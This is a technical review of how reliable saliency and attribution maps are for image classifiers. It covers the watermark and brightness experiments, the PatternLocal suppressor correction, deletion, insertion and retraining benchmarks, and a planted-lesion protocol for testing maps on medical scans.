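Gradient saliency maps don't follow image brightness, but they are notoriously grainy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) suggests that the derivative fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image, so its value at any single image may mean little. Averaging the derivative over noisy copies of the image reduces these fluctuations.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features on the way to the output. Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of small training photographs with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but its saliency maps still marked pixels in the patch. They call such maps untruthful, which seems too strong. The patch was independent noise, so it couldn't have served as a suppressor, but the maps may have accurately shown that the network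 was slightly sensitive to it, even though this sensitivity was useless.

Training also adds randomness. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, each from different random starting weights. All of them classified between 87 and 89 per cent of the validation images correctly. The researchers then divided the overall size of the average map by the size of the variation between networks. For gradient saliency this ratio was 0.59, which means that the variation was about 70 per cent larger than what the maps had in common. With a ratio *r*, the expected cosine similarity between two networks' maps is roughly

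$$\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}$$

or about 0.26 here, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation. On the same images and architecture, integrated gradients had a ratio of 0.70 and SHAP only 0.39. The coarser Grad-CAM maps reached 2.36.

For a photograph of a golf ball, two equally good networks produced maps that hardly overlapped. Blurring can't remove this difference because it isn't confined to fine detail. Averaging the maps of 50 networks would raise the ratio about sevenfold, but the average describes what the networks share, not how any one of them works.

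Shah and colleagues found no correlation between gradients before and after training, so these results don't imply that the original random weights survive. Networks trained from different starting points can also rely on different parts of an object, in which case each map may be faithful to its own network. Woerl and colleagues similarly argue that the variability shows only that a single network's map can be an incomplete guide to the data, not that the maps are wrong.

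### Why smoothing makes coherent errors convincing

People often blur a map or average it over small blocks to make it readable. For a block of *n* pixels whose errors have standard deviation *σ* and pairwise correlation *ρ*, the error of the average has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging over 49 pixels shrinks independent errors to a seventh of their size, but it doesn't shrink errors that all 49 pixels share. If the pixels' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five sevenths of the error remains.

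Suppose the true score is 1 on the object and 0 on the background, and errors with a standard deviation of 1 affect every pixel of a 224 by 224 image. In a map of single pixels, about 16 per cent of the background reaches the object's true score by chance, whether or not the errors are correlated. Averaging over blocks of 7 by 7 pixels divides the image into 1,024 blocks. If the errors are independent, practically no background block reaches 1. If the errors are the same throughout each block, about 160 blocks would still reach 1 in an image that was all background, and each would appear as a clean patch as bright as the object should be.

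Readers can tell from speckle that something is wrong, but not from a false patch shaped like a leaf, since they can easily think of a reason why the network might use leaves. A tidy map on a photograph is therefore weaker evidence than an equally tidy map on independent noise, where errors inherited from the background would have been visible.

A recent measure of noise in maps also misses smooth errors almost entirely. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, estimate noise by comparing each score with its eight neighbours. Their formula gives 1 for independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, but about 0.00001 for errors of the same strength that are as smooth as the blurred noise in *XAI-TRIS*. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise doesn't guarantee faithfulness or accurate localisation. In their own tests, the noise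 score kept improving as they raised a setting that spreads importance more evenly, and a completely uniform map would count as free of noise.

### The watermark experiment

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark and colleagues tested directly whether maps respond to what a network has learned or to what stands out. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, 128 pixels on a side, and put a pale, translucent logo with lettering on some of them. It covered 12 per cent of the image. They trained networks in three conditions:

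- The watermark was informative: 80 per cent of the dog images had it, and 20 per cent of the cat images.
- The watermark was uninformative: half of the images in each class had it.
- No training image had a watermark.

For each condition, Clark and colleagues trained 25 small networks with three convolution layers, using five random starts on each of five splits of the data. The networks trained with the informative watermark clearly learned to use it, since their AUC was 0.92 on test images where the watermark followed the same pattern as in training but fell to 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark stayed at about 0.89 however it was distributed.

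Clark and colleagues then made maps of every test image with and without the watermark, using integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two versions of LRP. LRP-ε divides each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. They did not test plain gradient saliency, patch ablation or Shapley sampling. Their measure was the average absolute importance of a watermark pixel divided by the average across all pixels in the image, so an evenly spread map scores 1. The table shows the results for watermarked cats, and those for dogs were slightly lower.

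| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |

The maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained without watermarks. If the maps had followed information, the left-hand column would have stood out. An edge filter, which doesn't use the network, scored 1.79 on the same images, and image brightness scored 1.40. On images without the watermark, the methods gave the same area scores between 0.97 and 1.24 in every condition. The maps therefore didn't show that, for networks that had learned to use the watermark, its absence was as informative as its presence. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

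Among the networks trained with watermarks, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 61 to 70 per cent of the variation in the scores. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. When all three training conditions were included, presence explained 45 to 67 per cent and the training condition explained 8 to 31 per cent.

The figure of 2 or 3 per cent understates the effect of training. Clark and colleagues calculated it over images with and without the watermark together, and the large gap between those two groups accounts for most of the total variation. For watermarked images alone, the averages and standard errors they report imply roughly 10 to 20 per cent, depending on the method. That is still modest given how much the difference in training changed the networks' AUC, but it isn't negligible.

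### Inverting the colours and changing the lightness

The watermark made the image brighter and also added sharp edges. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on images that encoded the darkest value as 1 and the brightest as 0. The pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks and showed no visible shift for those trained without. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, as the edge filter did.

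Multiplication by the input explains the reversal. Where the watermark is strongest, it raises a pixel's brightness from 0.3 to 0.86, nearly tripling it. In the inverted encoding, the same pixel's value falls from 0.7 to 0.14, a fifth of what it was. If the gradients were equal, the pixel's score would change by the same factors.

This result counts against the idea that the maps follow visual prominence, because the watermark is just as noticeable in both encodings. Inverting the encoding changed the meaning of zero from black to white. If two networks compute the same function of the picture, and integrated gradients use black as the baseline for both, inverting the encoding can't change the map, because the gradient and the distance from the baseline both change sign and their product stays the same. So the integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP maps followed the distance from the baseline,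 which coincides with brightness in the usual encoding.

In a separate experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole images. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation, and adjusted them to an average lightness of about 0.33, 0.5 or 0.67. In the informative condition, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the uninformative condition, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the third condition, every training image had normal lightness. Networks from the informative condition reached an AUC of 0.97 on test images with the same link between lightness and class, and 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class.

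This experiment measured the share of importance that went to the lightness channel. For every method except deconvolution, the share was higher for brighter images and lower for darker ones in all three conditions. Multiplication by the input would produce this pattern, since the average lightness value in the bright images was twice that in the dark ones. If prominence or novelty were the cause, dark images should have stood out as much as bright ones. Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by the input, gave lightness more importance on both dark and bright images, and only for networks that had learned to use it, as a map of learned reliance should. The study presents these results as histograms, without effect sizes like those for the watermarks.

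### Prominence or real sensitivity

Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the test image drive the maps, largely independently of the network. But a bright new region may actually affect the network's output. When half of the test images had a watermark, the AUC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87. The watermark did disturb these networks, so their maps could be faithful in giving it the most importance.

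This reply fits two of the three conditions. The networks trained with the uninformative watermark were hardly affected by it, and their maps gave it the least importance. But the networks that had learned to rely on the watermark lost the most accuracy when it became uninformative, so a map of sensitivity should have scored them well above the others. Their integrated gradients score was 1.89, only a little above the 1.72 for networks that had learned to disregard the watermark. This is the study's best evidence that the maps fail to show what a network has learned.

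The absolute values may hide some of the difference. If two watermark pixels have scores of 5 and −4, their average absolute score is 4.5, although together they change the output by only 1. A network that has learned to cancel the watermark could produce large absolute scores on a region that has almost no overall effect. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* averages the signed scores within a region before taking the absolute value, which would give 0.5 for the same two pixels. By this measure, the watermark's rank in its zebra experiment rose clearly once about 15 per cent of the training zebras had a watermark. Visual prominence can't explain the rise because the test images stayed the same.

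Zhou and colleagues also have evidence on both sides. As their networks learned to detect watermarks, SHAP assigned a growing share of importance to the right area, although the images stayed the same. Most other combinations of method and alteration showed a weak or erratic trend during training. The researchers also varied the visibility of the alterations, for example by changing the watermark's letter size. Importance increased consistently with visibility only for SHAP on watermarks, so prominence did not govern all the maps.

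Images with two objects allow a cleaner comparison, because a map could highlight either one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained one network to name a digit and another to name a shape in images that contained both. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Even guided backpropagation, which had failed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, passed this test. The images in those earlier tests mostly had a single main object, so a method could highlight that object for both a trained network and a random one.

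The experiments support a narrower claim than the title of *Feature salience*. Maps that multiply by the input depend heavily on distance from the baseline, and taking absolute values makes this worse, but the same maps also contain information about what the network learned. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely dismiss informativeness and novelty as influences. They also didn't control the cats and dogs, which may have received at least as much importance as the watermark, and they tested only one family of small networks with default settings.

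Their pairs of images would allow a more direct test. If the clean photograph is the baseline for integrated gradients, every pixel outside the watermark gets a score of exactly zero, and the signed scores on the watermark add up to the change in output that the watermark causes. If this total were large for the networks that rely on the watermark and small for those that disregard it, that would mean the standard maps did not show a real difference in sensitivity. Similar totals would support the view that the networks themselves respond to the watermark in much the same way.

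On coherent backgrounds, multiplying by the input puts false importance on bright areas anywhere in the image, so it doesn't explain the halos around the shapes in *XAI-TRIS*. Nobody has reported whether importance on the background of the flower photographs in *ChaosMining* follows the brightness of the petals.

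## Correcting and checking a map on real images

A user can't directly score a trained classifier's attribution maps on real scans, because nobody knows which pixels should matter. A radiologist's outlines don't settle this, because the network may rely on something outside them, as Cedro and Chlebus suspected of their X-ray networks. The user can still correct a map for suppressor pixels, test it by removing the pixels it marks, or plant an object in the images and check whether the map marks it.

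### Turning local weights into a pattern

For a linear model, the activation pattern corrects for suppressors by measuring how each pixel varies with the model's output. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* extends this idea to deep networks with a method called PatternLocal:

1. Simplify the image, for example into superpixels, so that there are far fewer features than pixels.
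2. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of this image, as LIME and Kernel SHAP do. Its weights are *w*.
3. Collect real training images and weight each one by how close it is to the image in question.
4. Apply the linear model to those images, which gives each a predicted output *ỹ*.
5. Measure how each feature varies together with *ỹ* across the weighted images.

The score of feature *j* is

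$$a_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_\Pi\big(h_j(x), \tilde y\big)}{\operatorname{Var}_\Pi(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

where *h_j(x)* is the feature's value, Π stands for the closeness weights, and *λ* keeps the result stable when few training images are close. The linear fit uses only altered copies of one image. The last three steps use real images, which is how correlations between object and background enter the map.

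The paper illustrates this with three features, *x₁* = *s₁* + *d*, *x₂* = *s₂* − *d* and *x₃* = *d*. The label is the sign of *s₁s₂*, and *d* is noise. The best classifier computes (*x₁* − *x₃*)(*x₂* + *x₃*), which equals *s₁s₂*, so it needs the suppressor *x₃*. At an input with *s₁* = 1 and *s₂* = −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), which gives the suppressor twice the weight of either informative feature. If *s₁*, *s₂* and *d* each have variance 1, the covariances with the linear model's output are −1 and 1 for the informative features and 0 for the suppressor.

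This clean result depends on the neighbourhood. The paper's derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but they change when only nearby examples count. With Gaussian closeness weights of standard deviation *τ*, the suppressor's importance relative to each informative feature is

$$\frac{2}{1+\tau^2}$$

At *τ* = 3 this ratio is 0.2. At *τ* = 1 the suppressor counts as much as the informative features, and as *τ* approaches zero the ratio returns to the uncorrected value of 2. In a small neighbourhood, the features hardly vary together, so the method can't detect the correlation it should correct for. A very wide neighbourhood includes images that have little in common with the one in question.

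The researchers chose the width, the shape of the weighting and *λ* in 200 trials, keeping the settings whose maps came closest to the known answer on validation images. A user with real scans can't choose settings this way, because the answer isn't known. The comparison also favours PatternLocal somewhat, because gradient saliency and DeepLIFT had no settings to tune.

### How much the correction helps

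On the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal clearly outscored LIME and the gradient methods in the XOR and moving-shapes tasks. But edge filters matched or beat it when the shapes moved over smoothed noise.

The researchers also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions, using superpixels and a convolutional network with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The table gives the share of importance that fell on the lesions and the earth mover's distance (lower is better here). "Top features" are those with a score above 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1.

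| Method | Share on lesions, all features | Distance, all features | Share on lesions, top features | Distance, top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 3% | 0.166 | 17% | 0.102 |
| LIME | 3% | 0.171 | 2% | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 11% | 0.101 | 46% | 0.166 |
| Gradient SHAP | 10% | 0.102 | 45% | 0.158 |
| Gradient saliency | 7% | 0.124 | 20% | 0.171 |
| Laplace edge filter | 4% | 0.131 | 0% | 0.185 |

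PatternLocal improved on LIME, the method it starts from, but did worse than every gradient method when all features were included. When only the top features were included, it had the shortest distance, but integrated gradients put a larger share of their weight on the lesions. That share varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, probably because so few pixels pass the threshold. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong.

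The way the lesions were added to the scans may have limited the gain. In the paper's formula, a lesion replaces the brain tissue with a constant grey, whereas Oliveira and colleagues multiplied the tissue by the lesion. If the images follow the formula, the lesions contained almost no tissue for a network to subtract, so PatternLocal had little to correct.

PatternLocal also needs aligned training images, so that a given feature covers roughly the same anatomy in every scan. The researchers expect standardised medical views to meet this requirement, but not ordinary photographs, where an object can be anywhere in the frame.

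### What the corrected map leaves out

In the three-feature example, PatternLocal gives *x₃* no importance, but raising *x₃* by 0.1 changes the classifier's output by 0.19, about twice as much as raising *x₁* by 0.1. The researchers call the method faithful because it uses the network's approximate output instead of the true label. This ties the map to the network, but the map no longer shows everything the network uses. Martin and Haufe share the concern about suppressors but acknowledge that the interplay between variables is vital to a model's performance. Like the linear pattern, PatternLocal can also wrongly mark a feature that the network ignores but that is correlated with one it uses.

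For debugging, it makes sense to keep both the corrected and uncorrected maps. A region that stands out only in the uncorrected map may be a suppressor or noise. Both maps describe the same network, whereas whitening, which *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* tested, requires training a new one.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests a map without ground truth. The program replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a fill-in value, a few at a time, and records the network's output. The faster the output falls, the better the map scores. An insertion curve starts from an image of only fill-in values and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map makes the output rise quickly.

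In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using 11 kinds of fill-in, such as zeros, the average colour, noise and local averages. How the methods ranked on deletion depended heavily on the fill-in. They show this happens even for linear models, where zeros favour integrated gradients and ablation, and added noise favours gradient saliency.

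Suppose a linear model gives two pixels weights of 2 and 1, and their values are 0.1 and 0.9. Setting each to zero changes the output by 0.2 and 0.9, so the second pixel seems more important. Adding 0.5 to each changes the output by 1.0 and 0.5, so the first pixel seems more important.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but because of a flaw in the test. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images very different from those the network was trained on. On such images, a method scores well if its first few pixels make the image resemble the training images again.

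Filling the removed region with a generative model avoids strange images, but on coherent backgrounds it can give correct maps too little credit. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a map correctly marks the snow, the generative model replaces it with more snow and the output hardly changes. The model also paints snow over the dog if a map wrongly marks it, which adds evidence for "husky". Similarly, a map that correctly marks suppressor pixels gets little credit if the model fills in the missing background accurately, because this restores most of what the network uses for its subtraction.

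Their remedy is to compute a fill-in image that produces zero activation in the network's last hidden layer. This gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping the image familiar, but the fill-in has to be computed separately for each network. A simpler check is to give the network an image that contains only fill-in. For most of the fill-ins they tried, the network confidently predicted some class, so those fill-ins were not neutral. A ranking that stays the same under several quite different fill-ins deserves more trust than one from a single curve.

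### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) because removing pixels produces images unlike those the network was trained on. ROAR replaces the pixels a map ranks highest in every image with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall more than it does when random pixels are removed. The paper describes two limits: the new network is not the one that produced the maps, and accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature is gone.

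In a coherent image, nearly every pixel has partly redundant neighbours. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90 per cent of each photograph in a dataset of 200 bird species, without using an attribution map to choose the pixels. The retrained network still classified 62 per cent of the birds correctly when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 5 per cent when they formed a single random rectangle. ROAR rates a map higher the more accuracy falls, so it would rate the rectangle far above the scattered pixels, although neither mask contains any information about the network.

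The same bias favors blurred maps. When Song and colleagues smoothed attribution maps with a narrow Gaussian, the average ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though smoothing can't add information about the network.

The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains how a variant called ROAD hides the mask's location by filling the gaps with noisy linear estimates. But smooth maps still have an advantage under ROAD, since blurring the maps improved their scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

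In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues re-examined ROAR on three datasets of small images. When they removed the top 90 per cent of features, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal. They trace much of this to the signs of the scores. If part of a bird counts as evidence for another species, it gets a negative score. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so that part stays in place and the retrained network learns to recognise the bird from it. Ranking features by absolute value avoids this.

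They recommend reversing the test by keeping only the top-ranked features, so that higher accuracy means a better map. Integrated gradients ranked first on all three collections in this reversed test. Retraining only the network's final layer on a tenth of the data is about 100 times faster and keeps the network closer to the original.

Cai and colleagues used the version that needs less computation on ImageNet, where they measured the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and for removing the top-ranked features. On a ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 21.5 and the plain gradient 2.8. On a Swin transformer, integrated gradients scored only 3.3, although a version averaged over noisy inputs reached 30. One possible reason for the low score is that the features' effects cancel. For *f* = (*x₁* − *x₂*)², the gradient is zero along the whole path from a black baseline to the input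 (1, 1), so neither feature gets any importance.

Part of their case for the new test is that integrated gradients win, as they expected on theoretical grounds. This is weak support, because the test removes features by setting them to the same baseline that integrated gradients use, and the work on deletion curves shows that such a match can favour a method. The reversed test probably has the opposite bias on coherent images too. Keeping a scattered tenth of the pixels was enough to recognise most of the birds, so speckled maps have an advantage over smooth ones.

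A fair control for any of these tests is a random map with the same smoothness as the real one. Another image's attribution map works well because it has a similar texture but was made for different content.

### Stability tests

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, altered about 70,000 photographs by rotating, shifting, brightening or compressing them or adding noise, and compared the maps before and after. They kept only pairs in which the predicted class stayed the same, since a map should change when the prediction does. On two of their three image collections, fewer than 1 per cent of pairs kept the same class after shifting, brightening or compression.

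On ImageNet, the coarse Grad-CAM maps had an average stability of 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.46 for integrated gradients, 0.43 for Gradient SHAP and 0.33 for LIME. The 100 highest values in the integrated gradients maps overlapped by only 6 per cent. But the test appears to compare the maps without rotating or shifting them back, so a map that correctly follows a rotated object gets a lower stability score. Anyone repeating the test should align the maps first.

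Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that stability isn't correctness, since a perfectly stable method may systematically mark irrelevant features. For example, a map that always highlights the centre of the image would be perfectly stable. On coherent backgrounds, false importance can be highly repeatable, because a network that subtracts the background will do so every time. Changing the background behind the same object, or retraining the network from different starting weights, is a more informative test.

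### A planted test on the user's own images

Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol from language research in which one inserts a known shortcut, verifies that the model uses it and checks whether the maps rank it near the top. For scans, the test could work as follows:

1. Take scans without the condition of interest and label them by coin flip, as Zhou and colleagues did with their bird photographs.
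2. Make two kinds of object, one for each label, such as compact and irregular lesions. For the artificial brain lesions, the researchers blurred random noise, kept the regions above a threshold and softened the edges.
3. Insert the objects in the way that real signs of disease appear. If tissue shows through a real lesion, overlay the artificial one instead of pasting it. Measure how much real lesions differ in brightness from their surroundings, and use the same range.
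4. Train a network with the same architecture and settings as the original. On unseen scans, its accuracy should be high with the objects and about 50 per cent without them. Replacing a compact object with an irregular one should change the answer.
5. Score the maps against the objects' known outlines, together with an edge filter, a random map of matching smoothness and a map that is always brightest in the centre.

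Contrast matters because almost any method, including the edge filter, can find a high-contrast object. The random map should be as smooth as the real maps because smoothness affects some scores, such as the IoU of a rectangle around the top pixels.

A few hundred scans are enough for a useful comparison. If a method and the edge filter were equally good, each would win on about half of the scans. Winning on 120 out of 200 is nearly three standard errors above half.

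A map may be right to assign importance just outside the object. As with the *XAI-TRIS* shapes, swapping the surroundings for those of another image would show whether the network uses them, although on scans a visible seam could also lower its accuracy. Removing the disturbance is a weaker test because, as Clark and colleagues point out, a network that has learned to suppress unwanted variation may not lose accuracy on data without the suppressor.

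This procedure tests a network related to the original, not the original itself. To test the original, one can transplant a real lesion into a healthy scan, keep the cases in which the network's output changes strongly, and check whether the map marks the transplant. The network may again be responding to the seam rather than the lesion, so transplanting healthy tissue in the same way is a useful control. Because the locations of the planted objects are known, they can also be used to tune PatternLocal, as long as the final scores come from different scans.

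### Why Gaussian noise is not a substitute

A method can pass such a test on Gaussian noise and still fail on scans. With independent noise, a network has no predictable background to subtract from an overlaid object, background brightness appears in the map only as speckle, and interventional and conditional draws give the same result.

Failure on noise doesn't carry over either, since integrated gradients located pasted objects much better on photographs in *ChaosMining*.

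Results may not carry over from one coherent background to another. Edge filters did very well on *Tetris* shapes over smoothed noise but failed on the brain scans, where the lesions are diffuse. PatternLocal beat the gradient methods on the shapes but did worse than them on the scans when all features counted. The planted test therefore has to use the user's own images.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. It covers the model and the exact output explained, the approximation settings and random seeds, and the results of at least one randomisation check, among other things. On coherent backgrounds, a few choices have an especially large effect:

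- **Baseline:** Sarpong and Commey consider zero almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image.
- **Value function:** for Shapley methods, whether hidden pixels come from a fixed baseline, interventional draws or conditional draws.
- **Patch size:** also the position of the grid.
- **Smoothing:** the width of any blur, and whether it came before or after taking absolute values, because signed scores can cancel.
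- **Standard of correctness:** whether the map should show what the model uses or what is associated with the label. The checklist has no separate item for this, but without it a reader can't tell whether importance on the background counts as an error.

A sufficient description can fit into a caption, such as "This map shows integrated gradients of the tumour score before the softmax, computed in 200 steps from the average training scan. We took absolute values, then applied a 3-pixel blur. The map is meant to show what the model uses. It outperformed an edge filter on 120 of 200 scans with planted lesions."
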